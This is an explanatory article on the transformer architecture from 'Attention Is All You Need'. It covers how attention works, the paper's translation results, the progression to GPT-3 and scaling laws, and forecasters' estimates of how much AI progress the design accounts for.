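# "Attention Is All You Need" (2017): the transformer and its part in AI progress

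## How the transformer works (June 2017)

The transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences such as text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, while trying to improve machine translation. The leading translation networks of the time took in a sentence one word at a time, but the transformer takes in all the words at once and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different words. It has since become the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, in the textbook chapter *Transformers*).

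Networks of this kind work on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, give the example of the German *Energieinhalt* (energy content), which becomes three tokens. Each token is then converted to a vector (a list of numbers), and the network transforms these vectors using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. It is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The training program computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the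 loss. It repeats this over millions of sentences.

### Translation with recurrent networks

Translation is awkward for a neural network because the two sentences usually differ in length and word order. The usual neural approach in 2014 was a pair of recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, the hidden state. At step t it computes

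h_t = g(U·h_{t−1} + W·x_t)

where x_t is the vector for the current token, h_{t−1} is the summary from the step before, U and W are matrices of parameters and g is a simple nonlinear function. The same U and W serve at every step.

*RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of translating "the green witch arrived" into Spanish. One network, the encoder, reads the sentence word by word and updates its hidden state, a summary of the words so far, after each one. The last hidden state passes to another network, the decoder, which computes a probability for every word in the Spanish vocabulary and outputs "llegó" (arrived). The decoder takes "llegó" as its next input, updates its own state and outputs "la", then "bruja", then "verde", then a marker that ends the sentence.

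Plain recurrent networks train badly on long sequences. During training, the gradient for an early word passes back through one multiplication per step, and over many steps it tends to shrink towards zero. This makes it harder to learn dependencies between words separated by other words, as in "the flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" agrees with "flights" despite the singular noun "airline" in between. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the leading recurrent network in language work before 2017, eases the problem by keeping a store of context separate from the hidden state. Learned gates, whose outputs lie mostly near 0 or 1, multiply the entries of the store. A forget gate erases context that is no longer useful, an add gate selects new information to store, and an output gate selects what to use at the current step.

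Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built an English-to-French translator from four-layer LSTMs with 384 million parameters. It compressed each English sentence, whatever its length, into 8,000 numbers before producing any French. Reversing the order of the English words raised its score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, which rates a translation out of 100 by its overlap with human translations. The researchers couldn't fully explain the improvement. Their best guess was that reversal put the first English words close to the first French ones, which shortened the gradient's path between them. If that is right, the distance between related words was already a serious obstacle.

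### Attention before the transformer

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-size vector was the bottleneck. Their encoder was still recurrent, but it kept one vector for every source word, and the decoder could draw on all of them. Before each output word, a small neural network scored every source vector against the decoder's current state. A softmax then raised e to the power of each score and divided each result by the sum of the results, which gave positive weights that add up to 1. The decoder received the weighted sum of the source vectors. For example, when the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put most weight on "Area" while producing "zone" and then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time.

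Trained on the same data, a recurrent translator with attention scored 26.8 BLEU and an otherwise similar one without it scored 17.8. The network without attention also got sharply worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention held steady even at 50 words or more. This is good evidence for attention, but the model from Bahdanau and colleagues was not the best neural translator of 2014. It reached 28.5 after longer training, while a single LSTM from Sutskever and colleagues, with no attention but a much larger vocabulary, scored 30.6 on the same test. Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea of attention to Alex Graves's 2013 work on handwriting, and credit Bahdanau and colleagues with naming it and bringing it to translation.

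By 2017, translation systems commonly used attention, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. One of the few exceptions was a 2016 model that Jakob Uszkoreit, later one of the eight transformer authors, helped develop.

### The case for dropping recurrence

Attention let more information pass from encoder to decoder, but an encoder still had to finish word 19 before it could start on word 20. That suits GPUs, the chips on which most networks train, poorly. Uszkoreit (2017) explained in *Transformer*, a post announcing the design, that GPUs get their speed from doing many calculations at once. The LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues processed about 1,700 words a second on one GPU and 6,300 on eight, so eight times the hardware gave less than four times the speed. Training took about ten days.

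"Attention Is All You Need" proposed keeping attention and discarding recurrence and convolution. In self-attention, each token's new vector is a weighted mix of information from the tokens in the same sequence. Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrent and convolutional layers by counting operations. In their comparison, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of each token's vector, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolutional layer combines. O(n) means growth in proportion to n, and O(1) means no growth.

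| Layer type | Work per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n²·d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n·d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k·n·d²) | O(1) | O(log_k n) |

The number of sequential steps limits how much of the work can run in parallel. A recurrent layer needs 50 steps for 50 tokens, while a self-attention layer processes all 50 at once. The path length is the number of operations a signal passes through to get from one token to another. In Uszkoreit's example, "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", self-attention connects "bank" and "river" directly, while a recurrent network has to step through every word up to "river" before it can determine what "bank" means.

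By 2017, convolutional translation models could already process tokens in parallel, like self-attention, but they were weaker at linking distant tokens. A convolutional layer combines only nearby tokens, so linking distant ones takes a stack of layers that grows with the gap between them.

Self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work (the n² in the table). This was not a problem for single sentences. With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention takes about a tenth of the work of a recurrent layer, according to the formulas. The two take equal work at 512 tokens, and at 5,000 self-attention takes about ten times as much. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested comparing each token only with those near it, an early example of the forms of attention that researchers later developed to reduce computation on long texts.

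This argument is based on counting, and it takes from earlier research the premise that shorter paths make distant relationships easier to learn. It needed experimental support, which came from translation tests in which the transformer outperformed competing models with less training compute.

### Embeddings and positions

The base version of the transformer represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers. For English and German, it used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so its embedding table has about 37,000 rows of 512 parameters each. The network starts by looking up each token's row.

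Self-attention on its own ignores word order. If someone shuffled the tokens, each would still get the same output vector, and "dog bites man" would be no different from "man bites dog". The design therefore adds a position code to each embedding, another vector of 512 numbers, which comes from sine and cosine waves:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

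Here pos is the token's place in the sequence and i numbers the pairs of entries. The pairs turn like clock hands at different speeds. The fastest completes a cycle in about six positions and the slowest in about 63,000. The fastest pair is (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. The slowest pair barely changes between these positions.

"Attention Is All You Need" uses waves to encode positions because the code for a position a given distance away is always the same linear function of the current code. The paper expected this to make relative positions easy to learn. Learned position vectors gave nearly identical results, but the paper kept the waves in the hope that they would also work on sentences longer than any in training.

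### Queries, keys and values

Self-attention first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of parameters to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the token as a receiver of information, the key represents it as a possible source, and the value is the information it passes on. To score a pair of tokens, the network takes the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In a trained network, the query of "bank" and the key of "river" can give a high score, and the value of "river" then makes up a large part of the new vector for "bank".

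The full formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ is an n-by-n grid of scores, one for each pair of tokens, which is why the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Bahdanau and colleagues had used a small neural network for scoring. The dot product needs about the same number of operations in theory but runs much faster in practice, because GPUs have highly optimised code for multiplying matrices.

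In a small example of the arithmetic, d_k is 4, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the tokens are A, B and C. Each value is a single number, whereas the real network uses vectors.

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Weight without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

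The scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2. Without the division by √d_k, token A would get 87% of the weight and the output would be about 11.5, much closer to A's value of 10.

Dot products tend to get larger as the vectors get longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d_k, the number of entries in the key. The transformer's keys have 64 entries, so a score would typically be around 8 in size, and a gap of 8 between two tokens' scores gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Small changes in the scores then hardly alter the weights, and the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model, almost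 vanishes. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio of the weights to about 2.7. Earlier experiments had shown that unscaled dot products do worse than the 2014 scoring method when keys are long, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these tiny gradients were the reason.

### Heads, layers and the mask

If a verb needs information from both its subject and its object, a single weighted average has to blend the two. The transformer therefore runs eight attention operations in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices and uses vectors of 64 numbers. The transformer joins the eight outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by a further matrix. Because each head is small, the total computation is close to that of one full-sized head. Uszkoreit showed one head in a trained English-French model that correctly linked "it"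 mainly to "animal" in one sentence and to "street" in a nearly identical one. Using multiple heads gave a moderate gain. On English-German development data, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads did slightly worse than eight.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. It expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. Each layer has its own feed-forward parameters, which it uses for every position. The feed-forward network gets less notice than attention but holds about two thirds of the parameters in an encoder layer.

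Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's output to its input. As a token's vector passes through the network, each step therefore adjusts it instead of replacing it. After each step, the network normalises the result by subtracting the mean of the 512 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. This keeps the values in a range where training works well. Later transformers mostly normalise before each step, which Jurafsky and Martin report works better. They also stress that only attention moves information between tokens.

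The encoder has six layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The decoder also has six layers, each with an extra attention step between the other two. In that step, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's final output, so it serves the same purpose as attention in the 2014 translators. After the last decoder layer, a final matrix and a softmax turn each vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The base model has 65 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the LSTM translator of 2014.

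The decoder's self-attention also needs a mask. In training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation, shifted by one place, and must predict each token from those before it. Without a mask, it could copy the answer from the next position. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If token C in the example came later in the sentence, A and B would split the weight 0.73 to 0.27, and the output would be 12.7. With the mask, the model can make all 30 predictions for a 30-token translation in a single parallel pass.

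The decoder has that parallelism only in training. When the finished model translates a new sentence, the encoder still processes the whole source at once, but the decoder has no translation to read, so it produces one token, adds it to its input and runs again for the next. "Attention Is All You Need" lists making generation less sequential as a research goal.

### Who did what

The paper credits all eight authors equally and states that their order is random. According to its contribution note, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformers, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the position codes. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones developed and tested model variants. Jones also wrote the initial code, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built the software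 library that replaced it and sped up the research.

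## From translation to GPT-3 (2017 to 2020)

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks, English to German with 4.5 million training pairs and English to French with 36 million, and scored the output with BLEU. BLEU measures how many of a translation's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. The score is lowered if the output is too short. Even very good translations score far below 100, because two translators rarely choose the same words.

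### The translation results

The paper also reports a big model with 213 million parameters, which has the same number of layers as the base model but uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and 16 heads. The best earlier single network on both tasks was a Google LSTM system with a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of a very large network for each token. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better still, but they multiply the computation needed for training.

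| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Training operations, German | Training operations, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, the big model beat the best ensemble by two points, and even the base model beat every earlier system after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs. On French, the base model scored below all the earlier systems in the comparison. The big model's French score is uncertain because the paper gives it as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text, without explanation. The lower score would put the big model just behind the two best ensembles instead of ahead of every earlier system.

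The compute figure comes from eight GPUs running for 3.5 days at 9.5 trillion operations a second each, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. This measures hardware time, because it assumes a given chip always runs at the same speed, however busy the network keeps it. By this measure, the big model needed about a fiftieth of the ensemble's compute on French. On German, however, it used slightly more compute than the mixture-of-experts system and more than twice as much as a single convolutional network, although the base model beat both with far less.

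Most of the recent progress in English-to-French translation had come before the transformer. The best single LSTM of 2014 scored 30.6 BLEU, and rival designs had added about ten points by early 2017. The transformer added roughly one more point and took much less compute to train.

### Larger models and another task

Vaswani and colleagues also varied the size of the base model and scored the variants on a separate set of German sentences. The table below includes perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

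| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 36 | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 4 layers | 50 | 5.19 | 25.3 |
| Base (6 layers, width 512) | 65 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 8 layers | 80 | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Width 256 | 28 | 5.75 | 24.5 |
| Width 1,024 | 168 | 4.66 | 26.0 |
| Big model | 213 | 4.33 | 26.4 |

Larger models generally did better, with diminishing returns. Going from two layers to six gained 2.1 BLEU, while doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 gained only 0.2. Perplexity improved more steadily than BLEU. For example, the eight-layer model had better perplexity than the base model but a lower BLEU score. The larger variants also used more compute, because they trained for at least as many steps. "Attention Is All You Need" presents these results as unsurprising and does not suggest making the model a thousand times larger.

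To test whether the design worked outside translation, the researchers trained a four-layer transformer to parse English, which means marking the phrases in a sentence and how they nest. Trained on only about 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100, against 88.3 for a recurrent network with attention and 91.7 for the best earlier parser under the same conditions. With 17 million more sentences, it reached 92.7. The paper states that only one earlier parser did better overall, though its results also list another at 93.0. The scores were still a good sign that the transformer was useful beyond translation, because the researchers had done little tuning for the task.

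### GPT-1 and GPT-2

A model that predicts the next token can learn from any text, while a translation model needs sentences that people have already translated. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next token on more than 7,000 unpublished books (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). They wanted long unbroken passages, so they rejected a dataset of similar size because its sentences had been shuffled.

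The model now known as GPT-1 is a decoder-only transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It needs no encoder because it has no source sentence to translate. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model for each task by adding an output layer and training the model further on labelled examples, usually for three passes through the data. They rewrote every task as a single sequence of tokens. For example, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model received both sentences with a separator between them. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, against 77.6% for the best earlier system.

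The paper also compared versions of the system across eight tasks. The full version averaged 74.7, a version with an LSTM in place of the transformer averaged 69.1, and a transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the architecture in this test. The 5.6-point gap between the first two may overstate the transformer's advantage, because the LSTM had only one layer. Pretraining also did not begin with the transformer. Radford and colleagues cite two earlier projects that pretrained LSTMs on next-word prediction and then fine-tuned them.

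GPT-1 could do some tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Its performance on such tests rose steadily during pretraining.

OpenAI pursued this with GPT-2 in 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, a rough filter for quality. OpenAI tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning. It wrote strikingly coherent prose but was still weak as a general tool. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that it answered only 4% of the questions in one factual test and was more than 35 points behind the best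 systems on a test of conversational questions.

### Scaling laws

GPT-2's results left open how much a still larger model would gain. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of size by training many decoder-only transformers, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. They fitted three formulas for the loss:

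L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula assumes that the other factors do not limit the model's performance.

The exponents are small, so steady improvement requires large increases in scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Small reductions can still matter. With unlimited data, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30 at GPT-2's size and 1.60 at 175 billion parameters, which means the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 10% to about 20%.

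The formulas let a laboratory use cheap training runs to estimate the results of an expensive one. They also suggested that the details of the design mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's shape of 48 narrower layers. But the formulas are fits to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that the curve must eventually flatten, since no model can predict text perfectly.

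The choice between a transformer and an LSTM did matter. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same data, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared them with transformers that had the same number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context just as well, but fell behind on later tokens, where a good prediction can depend on something hundreds of tokens back. This pattern is what the 2017 argument about path lengths would lead one to expect. It is better evidence for that argument than a translation score because it shows where in the context transformers do better. It does not show how much extra compute an LSTM would need to catch up, which forecasters later tried to estimate.

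The paper also tested transformers that reuse the same layers several times. These did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but they used more compute per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues then estimated that, as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore make its model about five times larger and use about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the split, finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. By that standard, GPT-3 was much too large for its data, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

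### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2's. Because loss had improved smoothly with scale, they hypothesized that the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt might improve as well.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt. The model was given an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples, then a new case to complete. For translation, the prompt might contain several English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence alone. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so whatever it learned from the examples lasted only for that prompt.

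On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. On the conversational questions where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 85. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that examples in the prompt often helped larger models more, which supported their hypothesis.

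GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some test questions had appeared in its training text. Brown and colleagues judged that this had little effect on most datasets, and they marked or withheld the results it might have affected.

### What made the growth possible

Kaplan and colleagues count about six operations per parameter for each training token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to compute the gradient. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, about 13,700 times the published figure for the big translation model. The comparison is rough because the 2017 figure is based on hardware time. Applying Kaplan's rule to the translation model lowers its total to about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations and raises the ratio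 to about 40,000.

Such growth would have been impractical if training runs had lengthened in proportion to compute. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about a thousand times the compute of the big translation model, but it trained for only about 150,000 steps, half as many. Each step used far more compute because the model was larger and processed 2 million tokens at once instead of 50,000. Kaplan and colleagues expected this pattern to continue. In their fit, a billion-fold increase in compute less than doubles the number of steps.

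Only part of this parallelism comes from the transformer. A recurrent network can also process many separate sequences at once and use larger matrices. But it has to work through each sequence in order, which for GPT-3's context would mean 2,048 consecutive steps. It cannot fully compensate by processing more sequences at once because, as Vaswani and colleagues had noted, memory limits how many long sequences fit into a batch. The transformer removed the need to process each sequence in order during training, and it also made better use of distant text.

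GPT-3 depended on more than the transformer. The eight-GPU machine that trained the 2017 transformer would have needed about 130 years to train GPT-3, and finishing in a month would have taken nearly 13,000 such GPUs. Besides the money for hardware on that scale, OpenAI needed 570 gigabytes of text and people who could keep the system running. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that one expert compared the work to particle accelerator experiments, which also depend on many kinds of specialist.

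None of the experiments included an LSTM trained at GPT-3's scale, so they don't show how well one would have performed with the same resources. They suggest that the transformer was one of several things GPT-3 required. GPT-1 and GPT-3 used much the same architecture, and nearly all the difference between them came from scale and data.

### Popular explanations

Rob Miles, best known for explaining AI safety, introduced the transformer to a general audience in Computerphile's video *AI Language Models & Transformers* on 26 June 2019. According to Summify's summary of the video, Miles starts with what a language model is and what it is good for, then covers simple models that look back only a few words, recurrent networks and LSTMs, attention, the transformer and finally GPT-2. He demonstrates with a phone's predictive text, and viewers still quote its loop of "on the phone screen on the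 phone screen". To illustrate attention, he uses the example of a network that captioned a picture wrongly. A map of the network's attention shows which part of the picture led to the mistake.

The video explains without equations why a model needs to use distant words and why parallel training helps. It does not work through the calculation, and one viewer wanted a step-by-step example like the one the channel had given for LSTMs. Summify's outline contains no conclusion about safety.

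In the sequel, transcribed on VoiceTube, Miles describes GPT-2 as "pretty much just a transformer" and attributes its results to size and data. He goes line by line through a news story it invented about unicorns in the Andes. The prompt mentions the Andes, and GPT-2 accordingly makes up a scientist called Pérez from the University of La Paz. Six paragraphs in, the story mentions again that the unicorns speak English. Miles is most impressed by these links between distant parts of the text, which he explains by attention. He also points out that the story mistakenly gives a unicorn four horns.

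Miles mentions that OpenAI had not released the model, then moves straight on to its training data. Boing Boing's *Computerphile explains the fascinating AI storyteller, GPT-2* reported that OpenAI had cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Miles draws no safety conclusion from the unicorn story.

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a text adaptation of a later visual lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, explains the mechanism in more detail. It shows how the surrounding words shift the list of numbers for "bank" towards "riverbank".

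## What forecasters have made of the transformer (2020 to 2026)

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much AI progress the transformer accounts for, because rare inventions are much harder to extrapolate than a steady run of small improvements. They usually measure a design's contribution by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the older method would need to match the newer one. If an LSTM needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss that a transformer reaches with 10¹⁹, the gain is 10.

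### How much the transformer contributed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) separately for each design. Besides a modern transformer, they trained a "retro" one that undid four refinements made since 2017, including newer position codes and a better placement of normalisation. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each level of compute:

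L = 1.9 + A / C^α

C is training compute, measured in operations. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable.

| Design | A | α | Fall in removable loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |

With more compute, the modern and retro transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements give a roughly constant advantage. The LSTM improves more slowly. When the transformer's compute grows 10-fold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match its performance, so the gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer grows with scale.

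The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a harder target of 4.4. Both are the losses of weak models, since 4.4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 81. At the compute levels of 2017, the gain was about 77-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Gains from different sources multiply, so the table shows each source's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

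| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other refinements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Earlier estimates of the transformer's gain are similar. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024) used more than 200 published evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 instead of new experiments. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's group credits the transformer with a gain of about 60-fold, and Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put it at 20- to 50-fold for models trained with around 10¹⁹ operations. These figures are within a factor of four of the 77, which is decent agreement for such different methods. Estimates of the gain from all algorithmic progress differ more, with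 Ho and colleagues' figure of about 22,000 more than six times the 3,360.

The 352 is much less certain than the 77. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to hold over a further increase of roughly 60,000 times. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate. When the researchers changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the predicted losses fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the predicted losses also vary, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together made up most of the total in every version.

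The LSTMs may also have been under-tuned. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. When training the LSTMs, they passed gradients back through only 32 tokens, which may have hurt performance. But the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer had little chance to use distant text, where the 2020 scaling-law experiments had found its advantage.

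### The case for data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attribute most of the recent gains to better training text. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave 3.7. Neither gain depended much on the other, since adding a data effect and a recipe effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

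This result conflicts with the MIT-led study less than it seems. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, so the comparison starts after the move to transformers. The comparison's factor of 3.7 for later changes to the model is also consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements since 2017 add up to less than a factor of ten. Their experiments held the dataset fixed, so they could not have detected a gain from better text. Fogelson has since explained in an online discussion that the paper measures progress in loss, not in performance on tasks, and does not claim that data accounts for the remaining gap.

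Patel and Han themselves warn against dismissing work on models. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, a benefit that small experiments hardly show. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had made a similar argument a year earlier, but noted that large laboratories were starting to adopt bigger changes to architecture.

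### Rare jumps or smooth trends

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is less smooth than exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. On this view, the pace of progress over the next decade depends heavily on whether someone finds another design as good as the transformer, and extrapolating past trends can't predict when that will happen.

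Such a design could also be hard to recognise. In the smallest comparison, the transformer with all its later refinements was worth a factor of 7.9, a small fraction of its estimated value at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. A laboratory that tests ideas only in small experiments would discard such an algorithm.

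The case for smooth trends rests on the combined record of many models. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did. A forecaster can extend both trends without knowing which invention comes next. However, the 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which is also consistent with quite uneven progress.

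A single invention can produce a smooth trend in measured progress. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and training compute for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. The measured gain from this 2017 invention therefore grows every year, even without further new ideas. This makes a steady past trend weaker evidence that new ideas arrive steadily.

### Baselines and limits on compute

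The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design with more compute each year. The algorithmic efficiency of these same models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

This is a problem for forecasts that assume steady efficiency gains regardless of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues name the *AI 2027* scenario as one of them. If much of the measured gain comes from running existing designs at larger scale, a shortage of energy or chips, or a legal limit on training runs, would also slow algorithmic progress and make new scale-dependent designs harder to discover. Small developers already benefit less. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms could give a total gain of only about 20-fold,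 less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over a decade.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, applies the problem to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Many models of the scenario depend on a ratio, r:

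r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is high enough, each round of improvements speeds up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns. Past data can overstate r because rising compute made existing algorithms more valuable. That part of the gain would disappear if compute were fixed.

Davidson accepts the argument but expects the correction to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's algorithms. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, so the gain is about 3. If the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 level of 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5. The difference is small because compute only tripled. It would be much larger for an estimate like the 352, which compares designs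 at a scale far beyond that of 2017. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

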